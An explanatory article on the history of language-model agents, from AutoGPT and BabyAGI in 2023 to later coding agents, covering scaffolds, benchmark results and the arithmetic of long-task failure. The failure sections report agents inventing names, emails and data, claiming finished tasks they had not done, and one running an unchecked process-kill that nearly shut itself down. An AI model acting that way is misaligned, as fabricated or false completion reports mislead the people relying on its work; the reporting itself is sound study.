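# Autonomous AI agents from AutoGPT to working products: why the agents of 2023 failed and later ones succeeded

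## What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it reaches a goal or the program stops it. People in the field argued for years about the definition. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), on a similar one, in which a model runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

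Two such loops became famous in spring 2023. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were small open-source programs that repeatedly called GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, to pursue a goal the user typed in. Within about three weeks, AutoGPT had 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a programmer's bookmark. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that count and also found it unclear how useful the programs were for real tasks. Most users soon stopped using them.

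Three years later a similar loop does paid work. Tim Dettmers (2026), in *Use agents or be left behind*, described eight months of automating his own job with agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer who writes as iximiuz reported in *Grounded take on agentic coding* that his production codebase had grown from about 100,000 lines to about 150,000 while he worked with agents, and that AI wrote most of the last month's additions. He wrote that he could not have dreamed of that pace in 2023, or even in mid-2025. Both were shipping the results, but they are skilled programmers judging their own output, so their accounts prove little about the average user.

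To understand why the loop disappointed in 2023 and succeeded later, one has to know which parts of an agent are the model and which are ordinary software.

### One call to a language model

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software turns into numbers; 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. A chatbot works the same way. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the software lays out the conversation as a script with the assistant's next line missing, and the model fills in that line.

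The model stores nothing between calls, so the software must send the whole conversation again each time. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because this growing transcript includes them.

The transcript cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the amount of text it can process at once. According to OpenAI's product page *GPT-4*, the standard version of GPT-4 has a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, and costs $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

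Those figures are generous for a chat, but a loop uses them up quickly. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the transcript. The program sends 500 tokens on the first call, 1,000 on the second, and so on, for a total of 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps. At step 16 the transcript reaches 8,000 tokens and nearly fills GPT-4's window. By then the program has sent 68,000 tokens of input, which cost about $2. A single long web page could have filled the window much sooner. Willison notes that providers now charge less for text they have just processed, but the discount doesn't raise the limit on length.

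### From text to action

A model that only produces text cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The program around the model, called the scaffold, reads the text and acts on it. Many authors call it a harness or wrapper.

Willison's example is a weather lookup. The scaffold puts an instruction in the prompt to end the reply with a certain marker and the name of a city if the model needs the weather. If the scaffold finds the marker in the model's output by simple pattern matching, it runs the weather function, pastes the answer (61 degrees, partly cloudy) into the transcript and calls the model again. A function that the scaffold offers in this way is a tool. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools run any terminal command the model writes.

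The model proposes actions and the scaffold executes them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, stresses that these steps are separate, so the scaffold can check, refuse or repair an action before executing it.

For example, suppose a programmer asks an agent to find and fix a failing test, which is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the answer. The model's input on the first call contains the request and a list of tools, but none of the code. The model outputs a command to run all the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the results to the transcript, including a failed test of the discount function that expected 90 and got 110. On the second call, the model outputs a request to open the file with that function. The third call includes the file, and the model outputs an edit to make the code subtract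 the discount instead of adding it. The model then requests another test run. This time a different test fails, because an invoice function elsewhere had been compensating for the wrong sign. The model requests that file, edits it and requests another run. All the tests pass, and the model outputs a closing message. The scaffold stops because this message contains no tool request.

Nobody wrote down that order of steps beforehand. The invoice function came up only because the first repair broke it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs it as it goes. It also insists that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at every step. In the example, the test run supplies it. If the model's first edit had been wrong, the next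 printout would have shown the error, however the model had explained the edit. An agent with the goal "grow my business" has no such test to check each step.

The loop also needs a way to end when the task is going badly. Schluntz and Zhang mention a maximum number of steps as a common one. Without such a limit, a model that keeps proposing the same useless command will continue to run up charges until someone stops it.

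### Where the loop came from

The loop is older than GPT-4. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set it out in October 2022, and their notation is worth having. At step *t* the agent has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the record of every observation *o* and action *a* so far, and it picks its next action on the basis of that record. Ordinarily the action comes from a set *A* of things that affect the environment, such as a search. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L*, which the researchers call a thought, changes nothing outside. It only adds text to the context, for instance a plan or a note on what has gone wrong, and later steps can draw on that text.

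ReAct tested this loop on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no further training and only a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, one or two examples were enough to beat systems trained specifically for those tasks, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several Wikipedia lookups to answer, the loop got 27.4% right, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning from memory without lookups.

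Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand. They attributed 47% to bad reasoning, and in this group the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search had returned nothing useful. Half a year later, AutoGPT's users complained of the same repetition.

It is not certain which part of ReAct makes it effective. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reran the ALFWorld tests with OpenAI's models and found that prompts that did not put the reasoning between the actions did better than ReAct's own. Substituting weak or irrelevant guidance did no harm and sometimes helped. These results suggest that the thoughts, or at least their exact content and position, are not what makes ReAct effective. They do not cast doubt on the simpler cycle of acting and looking at the result, which later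 coding agents kept.

### Model and scaffold

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model does not change them. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) states that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience", so an agent that fails at a task on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday. Anything it remembers from Monday must be stored in the scaffold, in a file or database whose contents the program pastes back into the prompt.

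Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training covers everything after that. OpenAI reports that post-training GPT-4 on human feedback made its answers more factual and closer to the behavior OpenAI wanted, but barely changed its exam scores. The company withheld the details of its method, so its report doesn't show whether GPT-4 was trained on long tasks with tools. Later models were. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, with making models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 suitable for agents.

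The scaffold is everything other than the model, and Guo and colleagues divide it into six parts. Fixing the failing test required all of them. An observation interface turned the raw printout into text the model could use. A context manager set what went into each prompt, including what to cut when the transcript grew too long. The control loop called the model and determined when to stop, and the action interface translated the model's output into real commands. A store kept the edited files and the history. The verification and governance part ran the tests, and in a real product it would also block a command that deletes the wrong folder, or ask the user's permission before running it.

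Developers can improve an agent by changing the model's weights or the loop and tools around it. Schluntz and Zhang's coding agent kept making mistakes with file locations after it had moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths from the top of the disk, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the weights. ReAct kept the loop the same and trained the model instead. After training on 3,000 successful runs of the loop, a small version of PaLM, with 8 billion weights, outperformed a version nearly eight times its size that had only been prompted.

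### From GPT-4 to the agent products

Some dates, for orientation:

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 30 March and 2 April 2023: Toran Bruce Richards publishes AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima publishes BabyAGI. Neither involves any new training of a model, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a newsletter essay of that April, points out.
- 15 April 2023: Fortune runs a piece by Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, and the title gives a fair idea of the mood.
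- March and September 2024: Devin and then Cursor Composer bring agents into professional programming, by the reckoning of a personal blog, techntrek (2026).
- March 2025: OpenAI launches a software kit for building agents.
- About May 2025: Dettmers begins the eight months of work with agents that he later wrote up.
- July 2025: OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT that operates a web browser.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex.

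Over those three years, companies replaced the models several times and also rewrote the scaffolds. Often the same company did both, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered.

### Two explanations

One explanation for the failure of the 2023 agents is a product overhang, meaning that GPT-4 could already have done useful work as an agent, but nobody had yet built the program it needed. The other is a capability shortfall, meaning that no program anyone could have built in 2023 would have made GPT-4 reliable enough to be worth using.

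Both views have some support. Willison says that a few dozen lines of code make a working tool loop but a good one takes much more work, and AutoGPT was only weeks old when it became popular. The models may therefore have had an overhang, meaning abilities that the early agents didn't use. On the other side, Latent Space was enthusiastic about agents in April 2023 but still expected reliable planning to require better models. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Those were exam questions, though, and a model with a terminal and a second try might have done better.

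The essay *On AutoGPT* predicted that as people improved the memory, prompts and tools around the model, they would soon find out which tasks were hard for the model itself and which had only needed the right scaffolding.

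## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked and what was expected of them

AutoGPT could run web searches, write files and execute code, while the first version of BabyAGI only kept a to-do list and produced text about the items on it. People usually mention the two programs together, but that version of BabyAGI can't be used to judge how well GPT-4 acts, because it gave the model no way to act.

### BabyAGI

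In early 2023 some people were asking ChatGPT to be the co-founder of their start-up, a craze called HustleGPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who also programs, told Kahn he thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company. According to *On AutoGPT*, he had GPT-4 write the code. He posted a prototype on Twitter on 28 March. A friend named it BabyAGI, and Nakajima then realized that the program would work better as a task manager than as a founder.

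The version Nakajima released on GitHub on 2 April had only 140 lines, 105 of them code, according to his notes from that month, which the GitHub user papiguy kept a copy of in *babyagi*. Nakajima adds that he does not mean to imply that the program is AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas).

The script holds a queue of tasks. For each task it takes off the queue, it calls the model three times, each time with a different prompt. LangChain, a company that makes an open-source toolkit for linking prompts together, rebuilt the program with that toolkit, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints the three prompts in full:

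- Execute: the objective, a list of tasks already completed, and the current task.
- Create tasks: the objective, the last task with its result, and the tasks still in the queue. The model should return new tasks that don't overlap with those.
- Reprioritize: the objective and the whole queue. The model should return the queue as a numbered list, in a better order, without removing anything.

In outline, the loop runs like this:

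```
queue = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task    = take the first item off the queue
    context = look up finished tasks in the store
    result  = model(EXECUTE, objective, context, task)
    save task and result in the store
    new     = model(CREATE, objective, task, result, queue)
    queue   = model(REPRIORITIZE, objective, queue + new)
```

Nothing in the loop checks whether it has reached the objective. Nakajima described it as an infinite loop and warned users about the cost of running it. LangChain added an optional limit on the number of turns.

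The store is a vector database. Software converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in LangChain's version, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program can then search for the stored texts closest to a query. This was supposed to be the agent's memory, but in LangChain's version the query is always the overall objective rather than the current task, and the search returns only the names of up to five finished tasks. Their results stay in the database, and the model never gets them when it executes the next task.

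LangChain's guide includes a three-turn run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task was to make a to-do list, and the model wrote one with four items. The second prompt turned that list into five tasks: gather the expected temperatures, collect data on rain, analyze the data and create the report, check current conditions, and publish.

On the second turn, the task was to gather the expected temperatures. The model had no internet connection or tools, but it produced a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, along with a claim to have gathered the data. The queue then grew to nine tasks, including researching San Francisco's historical weather and comparing the day's forecast with the average. Creating the report moved from third in line to eighth.

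On the third turn, the model gave the current temperature as 65 degrees with clear skies, and the day's range as 60 to 70. That contradicted the range from the previous turn, which the model couldn't have used because the program had passed on only the name of that task. The program then reached its limit and stopped, having called the model nine times without producing a weather report.

LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and its *BabyAGI with Tools* calls the execution step "just an LLM which made stuff up" before replacing it with an agent that has tools. In ReAct's notation, all of BabyAGI's actions came from *L*, the set of thoughts that change nothing outside the context, so it never received an observation from the outside world.

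The press was less clear. Kahn's article in Fortune introduces BabyAGI as software that can plan and automatically carry out a campaign to grow your Twitter following. Much further down, it mentions that Nakajima's original version "didn't actually execute its responses" and that other developers had since built versions that did. Anyone who read only the first half and downloaded the original would have been disappointed, however capable GPT-4 was.

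Many people who tried these agents weren't using GPT-4. In April 2023, Nakajima's script defaulted to GPT-3.5, the older and weaker model behind the free ChatGPT. LangChain's weather run didn't use GPT-4 either. *On AutoGPT* mentions that people without access to GPT-4 had to run AutoGPT on GPT-3.5. An anecdote from that month about an agent performing badly is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 unless it includes the model's name.

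### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer with an Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March. Latent Space counted 7,300 lines of code and about 50 settings in it, compared with fewer than 150 lines and 10 settings in the first BabyAGI. The goal in his demonstration was to develop and run businesses autonomously and increase the user's net worth.

The user gives the agent a name, a role and one or more goals, and the scaffold builds a long prompt around them. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, by Sequoia's Dan Chen, reproduces the code that builds this prompt in LangChain's version of AutoGPT. In this version, the prompt lists constraints, available commands, resources and standards for judging performance, and ends with the format for the reply. The standing instructions tell the model to make decisions without asking the user for help and to issue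 a "finish" command once it has completed everything.

The model had to reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read. One part of the reply held the model's "thoughts", which included its reasoning, a plan and a short statement for the user. The other held a single command with its arguments, such as the command to read a file and the file's name. The requirement for valid JSON was only a sentence in the prompt, so the system depended on the model following the format.

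The commands let AutoGPT search the web, read and write files, and run code that the model had just written. It could also copy code projects from GitHub, post tweets, generate images, speak aloud and start other agents. Users could add more commands through plugins. Chen saw the number of approved plugins grow from 2 to almost 20 in two weeks.

The scaffold provided memory by putting as much of the recent history into each prompt as the context window allowed, and it could save the rest in a vector database. Chen thought the database was overkill, because saving the history to an ordinary file "works just fine". Latent Space also wondered why everyone was using Pinecone, a commercial vector database, "to store like 10 things in memory".

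Before each command, AutoGPT waited for the user to type "yes" or give feedback, which went into the next prompt. A "continuous mode" turned off this approval step for a set number of steps or indefinitely. Latent Space warned that this mode was very likely to go wrong and that users still needed to watch it closely.

LangChain ran its version of AutoGPT on the same weather report task, with a search engine and commands for reading and writing files. The first reply began much better than anything in the BabyAGI run. In the "text" field, the agent wrote that it should use a search engine to find the current conditions, and its plan started with that search. In the "reasoning" field, it explained that its short-term memory contained no current weather information.

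If such a run goes well, the scaffold performs the search and pastes the results into the history. The model's second reply contains a command to write a file, with a report based on those results. The scaffold writes the file and records that it did so, and the third reply is "finish". The run takes three calls to the model, compared with nine in the BabyAGI run, and the temperatures come from an actual forecast. Both programs came out within the same few days of spring 2023, and the big difference between them on this task is that only AutoGPT had a search engine.

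Agents had more trouble with looser goals. Chen asked an AutoGPT agent to plan a daughter's birthday party. The agent gave the user a sensible plan to look at what the girl liked, then deal with the venue, guests, catering and budget, and anticipate problems. But the command it issued with the plan was to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist.

Even this mistake shows an advantage over BabyAGI, because requesting a missing file produces an error that goes into the history, where the next call can take account of it. When BabyAGI invents a temperature, it gets no error. But an error only helps if the model changes course, and Chen found that the agents often got stuck at that point.

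AutoGPT therefore already used the same loop as today's coding agents, with tools, a history and a human who could approve each step. But it had few ways to check whether its work was good. Chen describes a second call to the model, with a prompt asking for a verdict on the proposed action and the reasons for it. The model was judging its own proposals, with no check like the failing test in the earlier coding example.

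### The reception

Significant Gravitas announced AutoGPT on Twitter the day it was released, calling it an experiment to turn GPT-4 into "a fully autonomous AI" (Soter reproduced the post in his newsletter). Users could now give it any task they liked. Learning Ecosystems, a blog, collected excited tweets from 11 and 12 April, one of which claimed that a groundbreaking update seemed to arrive every hour. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AutoGPT "the next frontier of prompt engineering", and the phrase was widely repeated.

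On 21 April AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub. Sequoia Capital pointed out that this was more than Kubernetes or Node.js had, both of which much of the internet runs on. BabyAGI had 12,000. About three years later AutoGPT had 178,271 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, so it had collected over half of them in its first 22 days.

The 100,000 stars are good evidence that a great many programmers wanted an agent like this, but almost none about whether it worked. A star takes one click, and it doesn't show that the person installed the program, finished a task with it or ever opened it again. Kubernetes has fewer stars relative to its importance because companies use it without anybody being excited about it.

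There was much less evidence of actual use. Kahn found people who had posted videos of BabyAGI prospecting for sales, and others who had used AutoGPT to research products, prepare podcasts or write and debug software. *On AutoGPT* looked for accomplishments in the same weeks and found hardly any. The most credible reports were of market research, which GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could already more or less do with a bit more prodding. The essay also noted that few people were showing off results, even though the community normally shows off everything.

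One small coding project from that month looks better in hindsight. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* judged that the general-purpose agents could do little beyond making lists, but it also included a tweet from two brothers who had built a coding agent inspired by Nakajima. The user writes the tests, and the agent loops until its code passes them. Gizmodo reported that getting correct code out of BabyAGI this way took a lot of human guidance, but the tests gave the loop a check that didn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

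Imitators appeared at once, including AgentGPT, which ran in a web browser, and ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT whose user told it to destroy the human race and which made no progress towards doing so. Investors were already funding the companies that supplied the parts. Latent Space reported valuations of $700 million for Pinecone and, after an investment by Sequoia, $200 million for LangChain. Kahn thought the free programs might threaten well-funded start-ups building commercial assistants, such as Adept, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection, which had raised $225 million and was reportedly seeking up to $675 million more. Significant Gravitas raised $12 million that October. Investors were betting on a future product, so these sums are not evidence that the existing one was useful.

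### What observers expected

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* gave the most detailed forecast. He wrote that AutoGPT had so far achieved "absolutely nothing", but he expected "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as people improved the parts around the model, even with no other advance in AI.

His argument depends on how the agent divides work. It splits a goal into subtasks and splits those again, until each is small enough for the model to do directly. Suppose the largest subtask the model can do reliably is finding one supplier's price. Once tinkering makes "compare ten suppliers" reliable, the agent can treat that comparison as a single step and build larger plans from such steps.

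The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but at some point the model has to complete a piece of work, and the program has to detect that it did. BabyAGI was good at splitting a weather report into subtasks but never completed any of them. If the model is unreliable on small tasks, splitting the goal more finely gives it more chances to fail. Better scaffolding could help with that, or it could stop helping fairly soon, and in April 2023 nobody had the experiments to tell which.

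Mowshowitz was less optimistic about scaffolding than the term "step-jumps" suggests. He expected agents to remain severely limited in the short term and thought it would be fair to call them "overhyped", but he expected much more robust agents from the next generation of models, with GPT-5.

Latent Space was more excited and called agents the fifth "killer app" of the new AI, after text generators, image generators, copilots and chatbots. It also offered the rule of thumb that whenever someone trains a model for a specific task, software engineers can get an existing model to do that task sooner, though less efficiently, by writing scaffolding around it. The essay made an exception for planning.

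Sequoia, an investor that stood to gain from the field's success, imagined agents that would hire other agents and pay them per output. It also gave a sober list of obstacles, and Chen was more cautious still. He called a working autonomous agent in an unrestricted environment "an open research problem". Six of the seven items on his wish list concern the program around the model, including a better browser, a better way of choosing commands and smarter error handling. The seventh is better models, which he regarded as indispensable. He also suggested training models on records of agents at work, which hardly anyone else was discussing that April.

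Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discusses, doubted that these programs were agents in the sense that matters. She thought a dangerously capable agent needs a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes. She believed that nobody was close to building either one and that the financial incentive to do so was weak. Mowshowitz answered that code wrapped around a model could make its goals about as stable as a human's, if "the whole internet" tinkered with it for years. He also thought she was wrong about the incentive, and the money since spent on agents supports him.

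Others mostly wanted to wait and see. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told Kahn that what mattered would be which tasks suit agents and how robust they are once the public gives them all sorts of odd tasks. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the new programs could be much more powerful than language models alone, but he considered accidentally running up a bill with OpenAI the most immediate danger.

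A few of these forecasts had dates. Mowshowitz guessed that the economically important effects would start when agents got a model like GPT-4.5, or else in about a year. A year was too short, since in April 2024 Devin had been public for a month and Cursor's agent was still months away. His guess about the model was more accurate. OpenAI released a model named GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Dettmers began his work with agents that May.

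He also predicted that by the end of 2023 someone would have released an agent on the internet that no human could control or shut down. There was no well-documented case of this by then. Virtual worlds full of AI characters were expected within months, a popular one within a year, and many more in 2024. Early versions appeared in 2023, but no such world became popular on that schedule.

Latent Space compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015 and predicted that over the next decade people would hand over first some of the steering, then the monitoring. This handover has happened faster in programming, at least for users like Dettmers. Constantin forecast that dangerous, truly agentic AI would not arrive in the 2020s, which still have more than three years left, and probably not in the 2030s.

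In his best prediction, which he did not date, Mowshowitz wrote that successful agents would for a while be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded" than AutoGPT. They would rely on known tricks and manual checking, and ask a human when they got stuck. The coding agents that later became popular started out much like this.

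## How the 2023 agents failed

In April 2023, nearly all the evidence about AutoGPT's performance was anecdotal. Over the rest of the year, three groups of researchers tested AutoGPT, or agents with a similar design, on tasks with checkable results. The agents completed some short tasks and almost no long ones.

### What the tests found

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four language models in the same AutoGPT-style scaffold on WebShop and ALFWorld, the simulated shop and the household game from the ReAct experiments. In WebShop, the agent might have to buy a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size for less than $160, and it succeeds only if the product, its options and the price all match. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the study used only 50 WebShop tasks, along with 134 ALFWorld games.

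| Model | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

The four language models shared a scaffold, so the differences in their results come from the models. On ALFWorld, GPT-4 succeeded more than six times as often as GPT-3.5, which many people were using when they tried AutoGPT that spring. Vicuna, an open model, made no progress in WebShop because it couldn't write its replies in the required format.

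Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use because, with GPT-4, it beat models trained specifically for the ALFWorld and WebShop tasks, even with fewer steps allowed. Its lead on ALFWorld is convincing, but its lead on WebShop is about one percentage point over 50 tasks, which could easily be luck. The GPT-4 agent also bought something in 34 of the 50 WebShop tasks, and 22 of those purchases were wrong, too many for most people to trust it with their money.

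*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions that people find tedious but easy, each with one short answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and a stomach bacterium, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight minutes of searching and clicking to find the answer, 90. Level 1 questions take roughly five steps or fewer, Level 2 questions five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. One of the researchers worked for AutoGPT, which makes bias against the program less likely.

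| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

In total, AutoGPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly and GPT-4 alone about 20. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists similar averages for the part of the test with secret answers, 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4. AutoGPT's web searches, files and memory therefore added almost nothing to its overall score, and each answer took far longer. On Level 2, AutoGPT got one question right, while GPT-4 alone got about six, mostly by using facts from its training. Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone even on Level 1, although AutoGPT scored higher there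 in their own results. They suspected that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4 were partly responsible.

GPT-4 did better with plugins, add-on tools for ChatGPT. Part of the improvement came from a person, who selected the tools that seemed most useful for each question. Even so, the result shows that AutoGPT wasn't getting everything it could out of GPT-4. But even with well-chosen tools, GPT-4 failed on 70% of the easiest questions.

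METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, built its own agents instead of testing AutoGPT. It wanted to know whether an agent could earn money, rent computers and copy itself without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how four agents did on 12 tasks that METR considered easier than these. Three agents used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. All of them could write out their reasoning and run terminal commands. Three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves.

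Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and finding the email addresses of two recently hired employees. The agents often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't overcome the problems they ran into.

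### Failures of the model

Repetition was the most visible failure. For one of METR's agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. A loop can easily start when the error message after a failed command doesn't change the model's prediction of what comes next. The model then outputs the same command again, and the transcript now contains it twice. METR had also set the models to always choose the most probable token, which removed the random variation that might have broken the loop.

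Kinniment and colleagues thought that small changes to this setting, the scaffold or the training might reduce the loops. A scaffold can detect three identical commands in a row and block the fourth, but it can't supply the idea the model is missing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 with 32 failed runs of a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. Other kinds of models can loop too. One of the small trained agents that Yang and colleagues used for comparison repeatedly output "go to shelf 12" in an ALFWorld game.

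Agents also invented results. One of METR's agents was looking for recently hired employees and made up their names and email addresses. Another was supposed to count dogs, but decided to train its own image-recognition model and made up a dataset and the access keys it needed. This is worse for the user than a loop, which is easy to notice, because made-up results look like finished work.

Even when an agent received an error message, it often drew the wrong conclusion. One agent decided that its login details for the phone service were invalid when they were fine. Another gave up looking for those details after one guess. METR's Claude agent had to make its own scaffold restart after a crash. It guessed where the program was and wrote a restart script for that location without checking. It then tried to test the script by killing any process with "scaffolding" in its name. The agent would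 have shut itself down if METR had not put a dummy program in place of the real one.

METR's longest example shows an agent losing track of its goal. A GPT-4 agent had to obtain a student's Harvard login with a fake email (the student had agreed to take part). It delegated the background research to a copy of itself but left Harvard out of the instructions, and the copy researched a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote an email for that person, built an unconvincing login page and, after more than a hundred actions, got stuck clicking the wrong item on a web-hosting site. It never received an error message about the wrong person, so it had no reason to go back.

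### Failures of the program

The scaffold contributed to that last failure. Each copy of the agent started with an empty context, so it lacked anything the instructions omitted. GPT-4 wrote the incomplete instructions, but a scaffold that automatically passed on the original goal would have prevented the mistake.

The context window caused similar losses in a single agent. Like AutoGPT, METR's simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions when the window was full. An agent with no record of reading a page may well read it again. Karpathy blamed the limited window for AutoGPT's tendency to stray from its task. Window size can't be the whole explanation, because two of METR's agents used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens, four times the standard size, and the Claude agent had 100,000. They still failed, sometimes within a few steps.

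Saving the history in a vector database didn't solve the problem, because the text most similar to a query may not be what the agent needs. If the query is about booking a hotel, the search might return five earlier notes about hotels and miss the note that the trip was canceled.

Most of the agents also lacked any outside check on their work. In the ALFWorld tests, the Claude agent ended 79% of the games as if it had finished, but it had succeeded in only about one in ten of those. The scaffold accepted the model's false claims. ALFWorld can determine whether a task is complete, for example whether a mug is on the countertop, so a scaffold with access to that check could have prompted the model to continue.

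Some failures that seemed to be the model's fault went away when people improved the instructions. Yang and colleagues got poor results when they only described the tools to the models, and much better ones when they added one to three examples of each tool in use. METR had to work around faults in its browsing tool, and some websites had security checks to block automated visitors. Failures can be only roughly divided between models and tools, because improving either would have helped make up for weaknesses in the other.

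### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a small error rate makes an agent likely to fail a long enough task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. The probability of completing a task of *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length for 50% success |
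|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | about 693 steps |

If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step task only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time, which makes it usable for some purposes. A user who tries both agents on a long task could easily think the better one has acquired a new ability.

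The GAIA results roughly fit this pattern. GPT-4 with plugins scored 30.3% on Level 1. Level 2 questions take about twice as many steps, so the formula predicts a Level 2 score of 30.3% squared, or 9.2%, and the actual score was 9.7%. AutoGPT scored 14.4% on Level 1, so the formula predicts 2.1% on Level 2, but the actual score was 0.4%. The levels also differ in the tools they require, so the close match for GPT-4 with plugins may be a coincidence. But AutoGPT's per-step reliability was clearly far below 0.95. If a Level 1 question takes five steps, AutoGPT's score implies a per-step reliability of about 0.68.

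An agent can also repair its errors. If it catches and fixes a fraction *r* of them before they do harm, its effective per-step reliability is

*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If an agent gets 95% of steps right (*p* = 0.95) and repairs 80% of its mistakes (*r* = 0.8), the share of steps left wrong falls from 5% to 1%, so *p*′ is 0.99. Success over 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The calculation leaves out the extra steps needed for repairs and any new errors they introduce.

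Either the scaffold or the model can catch errors, with the same result. The scaffold might run a set of tests after every edit, or the model might notice that a page looks wrong and go back. A better model could also make fewer mistakes and get from 0.95 to 0.99 without any repairs. All three improvements look the same to a user, who only sees that the agent now finishes its tasks. This is one reason people can disagree about whether the models or the programs improved.

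### Whether the errors are independent

The formula assumes that step 40 is as reliable as step 4. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examines that assumption using METR's results on about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so Ord counted minutes of human work instead of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fit the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

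If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, this was 59 minutes. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR measured 15 minutes for that success rate. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take less than a minute.

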